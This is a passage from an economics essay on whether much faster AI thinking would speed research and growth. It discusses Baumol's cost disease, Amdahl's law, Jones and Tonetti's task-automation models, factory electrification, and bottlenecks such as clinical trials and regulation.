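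The effect on spending depends on how people respond to the new prices. They may largely give up the expensive product, as most households did with handmade pottery. In his argument about stagnation, Baumol assumed instead that people keep consuming the two products in the same proportions, so σ is 0. Each chair now takes less labour, so workers move from the factories to the concert halls.

The growth of the whole economy is the average of growth in the two sectors, weighted by their shares of spending. If half the workers start in each sector, growth slows like this:

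| Factory productivity | Share of workers in factories | Total output | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 33% | 1.33 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 20% | 1.60 | 0.6% |
| 8 | 11% | 1.78 | 0.3% |

The factories improve as fast as ever, but they employ fewer and fewer people, and growth drifts towards the quartets' rate of zero.

### Why cost disease is not a cap on output

Total output in the table follows Amdahl's formula with an f of 0.5, so it can never exceed 2. That cap comes from the assumption that quartets never become more productive. If their productivity rose 1 percent each year, concerts would still get more expensive relative to chairs and workers would still move into music. Growth would fall from 2 percent to 1 percent and stay there, so output would have no upper limit.

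The cap also disappears if σ is 1. Concerts become as expensive relative to chairs as in the earlier example, but people buy so many more chairs that each product keeps half of all spending, and growth stays at 1.5 percent forever. Relative costs can therefore rise whatever the value of σ. The slow sector's share of spending grows only if σ is below 1, and there is a cap only if the slow sector also stops improving.

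In the research project with 60 hours of thinking and 40 of bench work, a σ of 0.5 and a k of 100 reduce thinking's share of time from 60 to about 13 percent and increase output to 4.7 times its earlier level. The laboratory gets about 22 times as much thinking done in those 13 hours as it used to in 60, and 2.2 times as much bench work in the other 87. For each hour it spends on bench work, it now gives up 100 times as much thinking as before. The faster mind is the reason for the entire gain, although someone who saw only the time sheets might think it had become unimportant.

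Thinking's share of time does show how much the next speed-up is worth. Suppose k rises tenfold every decade:

| k | Thinking's share of time | Output | Growth per year at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 | 13.8% |
| 10 | 32% | 2.9 | 7.4% |
| 100 | 13% | 4.7 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 5.7 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 6.1 | 0.3% |

Output approaches the CES ceiling of 6.25 because bench work never speeds up in this example. A laboratory with a k of 10,000 would be six times as productive as before, but its output could grow almost no further.

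### Machines that take over more tasks

Baumol's two sectors have fixed boundaries, whereas AI can take over work that people used to do. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, therefore divide the economy into many tasks. People do some of them, and capital, meaning machines, buildings and software, does the rest. If capital does a share β of the tasks, output is

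Y = A(β^(1/σ) × K^ρ + (1 − β)^(1/σ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

K is the amount of capital, L is the number of workers and A is general productivity. The tasks are complements, so σ is below 1.

Automating a task spreads the machines over more tasks and concentrates the workers on fewer. If 100 people do 100 tasks and machines take over 50, each remaining task gets two people. When machines are plentiful, only the workers limit output, which approaches the same ceiling as for Tadepalli's human researchers, proportional to 1/(1 − β)^(1/(1−σ)). At a σ of 0.5, going from 90 to 99 percent automation raises that ceiling a hundredfold. Growth depends on how β changes.

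If automation stops at 90 or even 99 percent of tasks, output rises a lot and then grows only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks, or as fast as general productivity grows. These tasks are the weak links that limit output, and they account for most of the spending.

If machines do every task, labour no longer limits output. Machines make more machines, and each improvement in productivity raises the growth rate itself. If machines also do all the research, the model's output can become infinite in a finite time, as long as new ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. No real economy could do that, but the result means that nothing in the model stops the acceleration.

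In the last case, machines take over the same fraction of the tasks humans still do every year. If σ is 0.5 and that fraction is 1 percent, the ceiling rises by 2 percent a year, and the economy can grow steadily at that rate. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines end up doing almost everything, yet capital's share of income settles at about a third. Workers get the other two-thirds for a tiny and shrinking set of tasks, because those tasks are essential and everything else has become cheap. This steady path requires automation to be the only kind of progress. If machines also improve at tasks they already do, growth or capital's share usually changes over time.

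Aghion and colleagues also consider a mind that improves itself until its productivity at cognitive tasks is unlimited. If physical tasks are essential, the direct effect on output may be modest. The mind could still cause explosive growth by finding ways to speed up the physical tasks. Aghion and colleagues doubt that every such task can improve much, since the laws of thermodynamics, for example, limit the efficiency of power plants. They add that good ideas may also run out, and that better researchers would not change which ideas there are to find.

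### A hundred million times more transistors

A modern desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but Jones points out that nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers solve huge systems of equations almost instantly, but people still have to decide which equations to solve and which hypotheses to test.

The example is a good warning against multiplying output by k. It is weaker evidence about a faster mind, because a 1990s spreadsheet couldn't choose a hypothesis, however fast it ran. A mind of human quality could, so it would remove the weak link Jones mentions, but the experiment that follows would remain.

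In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti also use computers as evidence that σ is below 1. They show that information technology's share of US business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. Computers spread widely, but their price fell faster than their use grew, so their share of income fell, just as chairs' share of spending did in Baumol's argument.

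But that fall is small for such a large change in price. If the price of computing had fallen a hundredfold since 2000 and people had used it only for the same tasks, a σ of 0.3 would have cut its share from 4.3 percent to about 0.2 percent. People found many new uses for computers, which pushed the share back up. The observed fall could come from a low σ and a lot of new automation, or from a σ only slightly below 1 and much less automation, and we can't tell which from the income share alone.

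### Where past growth came from

Jones and Tonetti apply a task model to the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023 to explain the growth of total factor productivity, which averaged 1.2 percent a year. This is the growth in output beyond what extra workers and capital account for.

No historical record was available of which tasks machines had taken over, so ChatGPT's Deep Research tool was used to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines did each one in each decade. For private business, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

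Jones and Tonetti's main calculation assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3. A review they cite found that the elasticity between capital and labour averages 0.3 across many studies, while two recent studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these estimates are upper limits on σ, because firms also use machines for more tasks when machines get cheaper, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute. Kwa's lower limit of 0.5 for researchers at Anthropic concerns tasks within one job, so it and the 0.3 figure can both be right.

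With a σ of 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks makes their labour more effective by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percent a year. In the data, the rise was only 2.3 percent, which leaves −0.1 percent a year for people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of progress combined. Capital received 35 percent of income on average, so to produce overall growth of 1.2 percent, machines must have improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

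Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42 percent, and at least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared. Most past growth came from extending better machines to more tasks. By analogy, raising a faster mind's k from 100 to 1,000 would do less for the economy than giving it hands or having it design machines for the work it can't do.

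The size of that effect is uncertain. With a σ of 0.1, the lost growth is at least 57 percent instead of 87. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is twice the true rate, machines may have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, and the historical result nearly disappears. These figures are lower bounds, so machines' true advantage could be larger. But the result depends on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call heroic and plan to repeat many times.

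### Infinitely good thinking

Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti work out a simpler case. Suppose some tasks that account for a share s of GDP become infinitely productive, and everything else stays the same. GDP then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2 percent of GDP. With a σ of 0.5, infinite free software would raise GDP by 2 percent, and with a σ of 0.3, by less than 1 percent. If cognitive labour is a third of GDP and σ is 0.3, infinitely productive thinking would raise GDP by less than a fifth. A k of 100 would have practically the same effect, because thinking at that speed already barely limits output.

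Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar figure from the published version of Jones's essay, in which GDP rises by 19 percent when AI replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2.

These gains are so small partly because the people who used to do the thinking don't do anything else. If they could move to the remaining tasks and be as productive there as the inputs already in use, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ), as for a worker who can choose new tasks:

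| Share of GDP | σ | Gain if the freed workers stay idle | Gain if they move |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.79 |
| One half | 0.2 | 1.19 | 2.38 |

The truth is probably in between. An accountant can learn to care for the elderly or install wiring, but training takes time, and extra electricians also need tools and vans. Over decades, assuming that all the displaced workers stay idle seems much too pessimistic.

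### The simulated future

In Jones and Tonetti's full model, machines also help produce ideas. Higher output pays for more research, which improves the machines, so firms use them for more tasks and output rises again. Jones and Tonetti run this loop with two sets of numbers, one from the whole private business sector and one from the computer industry.

With the numbers for private business, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed at 2 percent. The January 2026 draft by Jones and Tonetti put this difference at 19 percent. The March draft, which gives the 13 percent figure, is still marked preliminary.

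The model's paths look the same for about 75 years under three assumptions about the very long run: people always keep 3 percent of tasks, their share shrinks towards zero, or machines eventually take over every task. Whether some jobs will always need people therefore has little effect on the model's results for this century, as long as automation continues at its historical pace.

If machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth would start at 4.2 percent a year, pass 6 percent by 2030 and approach 10 percent by 2040. Income would become infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential task. Even in this extreme case, reaching that point would take nearly 40 years, because the gains stay modest until machines have taken over nearly all of the weak links.

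Two quantities largely determine how fast the loop turns. If people improve at their tasks by p a year and machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks, the strength of the feedback is approximately

Φ = (p + x/(1 − σ)) / (growth of GDP).

Growth eventually explodes if Φ is above 1. Jones and Tonetti assume that p is 0.5 percent and that GDP grows by 3 percent, of which 1 point is population growth. An x of 1.7 percent then gives a Φ of about 1, and the computer industry's x of 4 percent gives about 2. In the exact model, an x of 1.7 percent gives a Φ of 0.95, which would lead to growth of 19 percent a year in the very distant future, so AI's effect doesn't stay small even in the slow scenario.

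With the first set of numbers, increasing σ from 0.3 to 0.5 would raise Φ to 1.3, and growth would eventually explode there too. This is only a rough check, because the other numbers would need some adjustment to fit the same history, but it suggests that the long-run forecast is sensitive to σ, which nobody has measured directly for tasks.

### The fixed list of tasks

The blog Bayesian Investor objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks. Workers have taken on new tasks since 1950, such as repairing computers and filling in spreadsheets.

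Jones and Tonetti reply that their model covers new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Simply adding tasks to the model would make matters worse, because when every task is essential, each new one could be a weak link. They also tried a version in which people invent new products that need new tasks. It gave many of the same results but required much more complicated mathematics.

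This answers the objection about spreadsheets fairly well, but it doesn't cover a firm that removes a slow task by reorganising the work, or a new product that replaces an old one. Coey (2025) makes the second point with Baumol's own example of the string quartet, for which recordings and broadcasts turned out to be good substitutes. Baumol had noticed this by 1967. A firm with a very expensive weak link has a strong reason to look for a substitute, so invention may raise σ over time.

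Machines won't replace human labour in some services, because some customers want a person to do the work. Recordings did not satisfy people who wanted to be in the same room as the musicians, and a customer who wants a human carer won't accept a robot just because it is cheap. How much people will pay for human work as such is hard to predict, because they have rarely had an alternative.

### Predicting AI from tractors and computers

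The blog Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones mainly about speed. It predicts robots with the general abilities of a human worker around the end of this decade and economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Growth in the fastest scenario in Jones's newer work reaches 13 percent by then. The blog argues that past automation came from machines that each did a few things, whereas AI systems now learn skills that transfer between tasks. Most of Jones and Tonetti's industry data end in 2017, too early to show any effect of this change.

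If machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks a year, the human share falls from 19 to 5 percent in nearly 80 years. At 4 percent a year, the fall takes 33 years, and at 20 percent, about seven. The rate rises over time in the simulations, but it starts from the historical figure. If Bayesian Investor is right about robots, the same model predicts very fast growth, and the value of σ hardly matters once machines can do all the human tasks.

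The evidence for such fast automation is much better for computer work than for physical work. Bayesian Investor relies on METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete, and claims that the trend extends to physical tasks. METR's tasks are done on a computer, so its measurements don't support that claim. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than twenty years after the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, an American race for driverless vehicles.

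Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, suggests several changes to Jones and Tonetti's model. It has a single stock of ideas that improves productivity everywhere, but researchers would presumably concentrate on the weak links, where profits are highest. Jones himself says weak links earn high returns. The model also has no separate loop in which AI research improves AI, and it assumes that machines never make a person better at a task the person still does. But an electrician who gets instant advice from an AI might well rewire a house sooner.

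The computer-industry scenario is a partial reply, since Jones and Tonetti designed it to represent a break with the past. But it only speeds up the old process. It doesn't direct research toward the slowest tasks, and it still assumes that ideas get harder to find at the rate seen in human research. Coey admits that proposing such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

### Zero growth in a rich economy

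In an earlier essay, Coey accepts cost disease but disputes what people infer from it. In his example, an economy makes only houses and code, and only coding becomes more productive. If σ is below 1, workers move into building, and both code's share of spending and economic growth fall towards zero. But people may by then be far richer than at the start. Coey compares this to artificial light, which became enormously cheaper over two centuries and now takes up little of anyone's budget.

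How much richer depends on σ. If half of spending goes to code at first and coding becomes infinitely productive, growth ends at zero in every row of this table:

| σ | Final living standard compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1,024 |

So a forecast that growth will eventually return to zero is compatible with a twofold gain or a thousandfold one. The size of the gain depends on the sum of all the growth before then. GDP statistics would record that sum correctly in this example because, at given prices, people want the two products in the same proportions whatever their income. Coey notes in a footnote that the statistics can be wrong when tastes change with income, or when new products and better quality go unmeasured.

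Health may be the most important gain that GDP measures badly. Conversable Economist suggests that research with AI could benefit people more through extra years of healthy life than through economic growth. Clinical trials would still delay these gains.

### Feedback between sectors

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek model the separate feedback loops that Coey found missing. They divide research into sectors, such as software and chips, where progress in one speeds up research in the others. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth explodes if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

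In their simple simulation, based on recent trends in AI, machines do all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Output becomes infinite within six years. Jones and Tonetti's extreme scenario takes nearly 40 years to reach that point, although it lets machines improve quickly throughout the economy.

Weak links probably explain much of that difference. Aghion and colleagues found that partial automation can lead to an explosion when σ is 1, but that an explosion requires machines to do every task when σ is below 1 and the set of automated tasks is fixed. If tasks were strong complements, an explosion within six years would be very hard to produce with machines doing only 5 percent of the work outside software. The simple simulation therefore presumably makes substitution between tasks fairly easy.

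Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks don't overturn their result as long as machines take over further tasks fast enough. In the task model, this could work because the ceiling rises by about x/(1 − σ) in each year that machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks. With a σ of 0.3 and the historical x of 1.7 percent, the ceiling rises by 2.4 percent a year. With an x of 10 percent, it would rise by 14 percent a year, provided that firms could build the machines quickly enough. A faster mind could help design those machines, but someone would still have to build the factories.

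## Factory electrification and the redesign of work

American manufacturers began to replace steam engines with electric motors in the 1880s, but factory productivity grew slowly until after the First World War. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why the computers of his day had done so little for measured productivity. In his account, motors brought large gains only once manufacturers had rebuilt their factories to suit them. Amdahl's and Gustafson's laws both assume that a job keeps the same steps when part of it speeds up. Electrification changed the steps, and the gains were larger than the cost of steam power would have suggested.

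### Motors in factories built for steam

A steam-age factory usually had one engine, which turned metal shafts hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains the drawbacks. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if this put the next step in production at the other end of the building. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

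Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. At first, they replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one such motor drove 1,200 looms. From the 1890s, some factories used *group drive*, in which each of several motors turned a short shaft for one group of machines. These factories could switch off the groups they didn't need, and typically used 20 to 25 percent less coal.

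Fuel made up 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the fuel savings from electrification came to less than 1 percent of the total. Devine puts the whole cost of driving the machines, including equipment and upkeep, at under a tenth of production costs and probably nearer a twentieth. Amdahl's formula, with cost in place of time, implies that eliminating that whole cost would have raised output per dollar by at most 11 percent, and probably by about 5 percent.

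### A motor for every machine

With *unit drive*, each machine has its own motor. Once the shafts were gone, manufacturers could arrange the machines in the order the product passed through them, so workers spent less time carrying parts. Cranes could travel overhead where the belts used to run. One engineer said in 1895 that getting heavy pieces in and out of a machine often took longer than cutting them, so cranes shortened a step that a better steam engine would not have sped up. Belts also slipped and offered only a few speeds, whereas a machine with its own motor could run steadily at the speed that suited the work.

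In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. That is well above the 5 to 11 percent that free power could have brought. These reports aren't impartial, since Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors, and disappointed customers were probably less likely to give talks to engineering societies. But some buyers cared little about the power bill. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

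Unit drive needed far more motor capacity, often five to seven times as much as a single motor driving the same group of machines. Each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's heaviest load, while a shared motor could be smaller because the machines did not all work hard at once. This would have looked wasteful at ordinary steam-age prices, but manufacturers accepted it because it saved labour, floor space and time.

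### Forty years from the first motors

Devine's figures show how long the change took. Productivity here is relative to 1899:

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Output per hour rose by 28 percent in the twenty years to 1919 and by 72 percent in the ten years after that. Output per unit of capital had been falling for decades, then rose by about half.

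David attributed the delay mainly to the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" (quoted in Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). An owner had already paid for the old building and its shafts, so a new factory had to save enough to cover its entire cost. A firm that needed a new factory anyway could design it for motors from the start.

Power supply, machine design and expertise also had to change. Until the big electricity companies expanded, many manufacturers had to generate their own power. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and pulleys. In 1904 an engineer called for a complete redesign, and a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as only a trend. Each industry also had to work out its own details, and David stressed how long it took to train enough architects and engineers to build the new kind of factory.

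### Doubts about the account

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, estimate that total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few isolated inventions. In the 1920s, the industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital.

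But David and Wright no longer attribute all of the gain to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe, which had brought over a million people a year, stopped with the war, and Congress then restricted it. Industrial hourly wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers hired more carefully and workers changed jobs less often. The moving assembly line also spread in these years, and it was a separate invention, though it worked better with electric motors. We can therefore conclude from the 1920s that redesign and cheap power together preceded a large gain, but not how much of it redesign produced.

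The timing is also in dispute. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, statistically separated the long-run trend in output per hour from the business cycle. They found that the American trend accelerated mostly between 1906 and 1924, and that part of the rapid growth of the 1920s was cyclical. David and Wright had denied that the business cycle explained the jump. If Ristuccia and Solomou are right, some of the improvement came before unit drive was common. Nobody counted how many factories used each system, so it is hard to be more precise. Devine inferred the spread of unit drive from engineering debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of the electricity companies.

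Ristuccia and Solomou also compared four countries. In Britain and Japan, which electrified more slowly than the United States, the acceleration came later, as David's account would predict. Germany had no clear acceleration. Its output per hour grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1925 to 1938, about as fast as in its good years before the war, which wasn't enough to make up for what it had lost in between.

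These objections weaken the details of David's account more than its outline. Direct savings on power were small, and the larger gains that manufacturers reported from changing their layouts came decades later. In an earlier version of the paper, David (1989) warned that the comparison between computers and electricity has many limitations if taken very literally. One important difference is that a faster mind, unlike a motor, can help design the new factory.

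### Short-run and long-run substitution

When the price of petrol doubles, drivers can do little in the first week except make fewer trips. Within a few years they can buy smaller cars, and eventually some will move closer to work. Economists call this pattern the *Le Chatelier principle*, which holds that people respond to a price change at least as strongly when they can adjust more things. Paul Samuelson brought the principle into economics in the 1940s. It is named after a French chemist who studied how chemical mixtures respond to a disturbance.

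Samuelson's result is strictly about small changes, and in some odd cases it fails for large ones. For changes of any size, we can rely on the simpler fact that adding options to a list can't make the best one worse. A factory owner who can keep the shafts or remove them will do at least as well as one who has to keep them, if we ignore the cost of the change.

σ depends on how much people can change in the period under study. In a factory full of shafts, cheaper power was a poor substitute for labour because the owner could do little with it except turn the same shafts. In a new building, extra motor capacity could replace some of the labour of carrying things. Similarly, a laboratory that gets a faster mind on Monday will still run the experiments already planned for that week, so σ is close to 0. By the next year it may have changed its methods, so σ may be higher.

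### A second technique for the research project

A *technique* is a way of doing a job that takes particular amounts of thinking and other work. So far the research project has had only one, which takes 60 hours of thinking and 40 at the bench. Suppose another takes 200 hours of thinking and only 10 at the bench. For example, the researcher might spend weeks working out which few samples could settle the question, instead of having the technician test a whole shelf.

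At ordinary speed, nobody would use the second technique. It takes 210 hours instead of 100, because 140 extra hours of thinking save only 30 hours at the bench. When thinking is 100 times faster, those 140 extra hours take 1.4 hours of clock time, and saving 30 hours at the bench is a bargain:

| k | Old technique | New technique | Gain with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 hours | 210 hours | 1 |
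| 2 | 70 | 110 | 1.43 |
| 4.67 | 52.9 | 52.9 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 46 | 30 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 12 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 40.1 | 10.2 | 9.8 |
| No limit | 40 | 10 | 10 |

With a k of 100, the project takes 12 hours and the gain is 8.3, although Amdahl's law put the limit at 2.5. That limit applied to the old technique, which the laboratory has stopped using. The new limit is 10, because the original project took 100 hours and the new technique still needs 10 hours at the bench. A third technique that needed only one hour at the bench would raise the limit to 100, however much thinking it needed. But if it needed 2,000 hours of thinking, it would be the quickest of the three only when k was above 200.

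The limit on the gain therefore depends on the known technique that needs the least bench work, and the current technique may need much more. In the dispute over *AI 2027*, the best reply was that choosing better experiments gets around Amdahl's law, and that is also a change of technique.

The gain of 8.3 falls between the uplift on old tasks (100/40.6, or 2.46) and the uplift on new tasks (210/12, or 17.5), as it should for a worker who chooses well. This order holds here even if a third more of everything isn't worth a third more, because the laboratory completes the same project either way.

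Reporting only the 17.5 would be the same mistake as counting a website as 120 hours of work. Before the speed-up, the project took 100 hours, and nobody would have spent 210 on it.

In this laboratory, the measured value of σ would depend on k. While k is below 4.67, the laboratory keeps the old technique and uses thinking and bench work in fixed proportions, so σ is 0. At a k of 100, the CES formula for movable time gives a gain of 8.3 if σ is about 0.75. As k rises further, the σ that fits the gain falls towards 0.6, because the laboratory has no more techniques to switch to. A trial in which AI made researchers twice as fast could therefore yield an estimate of 0 for σ but provide almost no evidence about what would happen at a k of 100.

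### Rigid techniques that add up to a flexible whole

A choice between two techniques produces one sudden switch, but many techniques together can produce a smooth response. The economist Hendrik Houthakker showed this for an industry in 1955. In his model, each firm needs fixed amounts of labour and material per unit of output and cannot substitute one for the other. When wages rise, the firms that need the most labour per unit shut down, so the industry as a whole uses less labour per unit. If the firms' input requirements follow a certain statistical pattern, the industry's output behaves exactly as in the Cobb–Douglas case.

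The pattern is the Pareto distribution, which often describes large fortunes and the sizes of cities. It has no typical upper size. If a tenth of the people with at least a million dollars have at least five million, then a tenth of those with at least five million have at least 25 million.

Charles Jones, whose later work on weak links implies such small gains for the US economy, applied the idea to inventions in 2005. In his model, researchers keep discovering new techniques, and a firm uses whichever is best for the inputs it has. Each technique can be quite rigid, but if the quality of the discoveries follows a Pareto distribution, σ is 1 in the long run, when firms can choose among all of them.

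For the research project, this would mean that someone could always find a way to halve the bench work by doing about 59 percent more thinking. The first such trade would change the project from 60 hours of thinking and 40 at the bench to about 95 and 20. With a k of 100, the laboratory would keep making these trades until a project took 379 hours of thinking and 2.5 hours at the bench. The project would then take 6.3 hours of clock time, a gain of 15.8, which is the same Cobb–Douglas figure as for a worker with a σ of 1.

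The model makes a high σ plausible even if nobody is flexible in the short run, but it assumes an endless list of techniques, which must be false for some kinds of work. A study of whether mice live longer on a certain diet might get by with fewer mice or less time, but three minutes of observation probably couldn't answer the question. Once a laboratory has cut bench work to the minimum, thinking and bench work are strict complements again. Discovering the techniques also requires some bench work.

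Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ = 0.3) could be right for the next few years but too low for a forecast that runs to 2075.

### Ways around a bottleneck

Amodei expects that, over time, intelligence "increasingly routes around" the factors that limit it but never removes them completely. In the two-technique example, this means switching from the old technique to the new one. It is harder to say how long the switch takes.

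Suppose that planning the change would take 500 hours at ordinary speed, and that ordering equipment, rebuilding the laboratory and testing the new method take another 500. A faster mind with a k of 100 does the planning in five hours. The change still takes 505 hours, because redesign is a project like any other, and Amdahl's law limits it too. If the laboratory has to close in the meantime, its gain over the whole period since the faster mind arrived looks like this:

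| Time since arrival | Gain if it keeps the old technique | Gain if it switches |
|---|---|---|
| 505 hours | 2.46 | 0 |
| 717 hours | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| 2,000 hours | 2.46 | 6.2 |
| 10,000 hours | 2.46 | 7.9 |

An observer who measured output after 505 hours would conclude that AI had stopped the laboratory's work. Pethokoukis says of new technology in general that money and time spent on learning and new equipment don't raise output at first. A richer laboratory could build the new facilities next to the old ones without losing any output, which is roughly how unit drive spread. But a mind that thought 1,000 times faster instead of 100 times faster would bring the switch forward by only four and a half hours.

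How much a faster mind shortens a delay depends on what causes the delay. Engineers saw the advantages of unit drive around 1900, and by 1904 most observers expected it to replace other systems for nearly all large tools. It became common about twenty years later. In the meantime, manufacturers were mostly waiting for old factories to wear out, for cheap electricity and for suitable machines. Faster thinking would have helped to design the machines and layouts, and might have replaced some of the training that David describes. It would not have built power stations or made owners more willing to scrap working factories.

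Amodei's best example is a delay of the other kind. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He thinks many such discoveries are waiting for someone to make the connection. Biologists spent some of those 25 years on experiments to find out what CRISPR does in bacteria, so a lack of thinking wasn't the only cause of the delay. But if most of the time passed without anyone having the idea, a faster mind could have shortened the delay a lot.

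Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients to show it with the same certainty. A better drug therefore gets around a bottleneck by shortening its own trial. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. But smaller trials don't make side effects appear any sooner. If a harm takes five years to appear, the choice is still to wait five years or accept the risk.

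A faster mind can write an application to a regulator in minutes, but permission still comes slowly because officials read the application at ordinary speed and may want to meet the following month. Amodei suggests that intelligence could help improve the clinical trial system or set up places with less bureaucracy. Either would need many people's consent, and he lists laws and people's reluctance to change their habits among the limits on intelligence. Some of these delays exist because people want time to object, so it isn't obvious that a faster mind should try to remove them.

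Amodei's forecast is fairly restrained in these terms. He guesses that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, and is very sceptical that it could bring 100 years of progress in one year. His guess amounts to a tenfold speedup from millions of copies that each think up to 100 times faster than a person. If thinking is practically unlimited, Amdahl's formula implies that about a tenth of today's research time can't be shortened, even after a decade of redesign. He thinks experiments have to be repeated some minimum number of times, because nobody can deduce certain things in advance.

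That tenth is a guess from experience and could be too high or too low. It is hard to prove that a bottleneck has no way around it, because the proof would have to cover methods nobody has thought of yet. The laws of physics provide such a proof in a few cases. In all other cases, the existence of a way around is a reason for optimism about the long run, but it doesn't mean a company will have one by next year.

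### How little slow work a job requires

The limit on the gain depends on the minimum amount of slow work a job requires, but published estimates nearly always show how people spend their time now, which can't be substituted for that minimum.

Christine Sinsky and colleagues followed 57 American physicians for 430 hours in a study published in 2016. The physicians spent 27 percent of the working day face to face with patients and 49 percent on records and desk work. The observers recorded what the physicians did without asking how much of it the patients needed, so the 27 percent figure doesn't establish that AI could make physicians at most 1/0.27, or 3.7, times as productive.

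If half of the time with patients is habit, and patients would do just as well without it, the unavoidable part is 13.5 percent and the limit is 7.4. The original limit could also be too high. If half of the desk work is pointless, a clinic could drop it today without AI. That would cut the day to about 75 percent of its present length, and AI could then shorten it by a factor of at most 2.8. The same observations are consistent with all three limits.

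The shares of time that coding agents spend waiting for their tools and the 60 and 40 hours in the research project have the same weakness, because they describe how the work is done now. They give the right limit for the next few months, while people keep working in the same way, but become less reliable as more of the work changes.

Since the 1970s, economists have had methods for comparing organisations that do the same job, such as hospitals or bank branches, and finding those that use the least of some input. Among clinics whose patients recover equally well, using the best clinic's time with patients would be clearly better than using the average. But even the best clinic is organised around thinking at ordinary speed, just as every factory in 1880 was organised around shafts. In the two-technique example, every well-run laboratory would use 40 hours of bench work before the faster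 mind arrived, because the alternative took more than twice as long. A survey of these laboratories would give a minimum of 40 hours, although the true minimum was 10.

A more direct test would be to pay a few laboratories to answer a question with as little bench work as possible, using as much of other people's thinking time as they like. Nobody routinely works this way because it would be expensive and slow at ordinary thinking speed. The test would miss techniques that only a very long search could find, but it might show quite cheaply that the old figure of 40 was far too high.

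Rules that require a person may also take less of that person's time than they appear to. If the law says a radiologist must sign every scan report, signing takes seconds, and an AI could legally do most of the reading. If the law says the radiologist must read each scan independently, it requires the full reading time. Records of how long radiologists take per scan would be the same in both cases.
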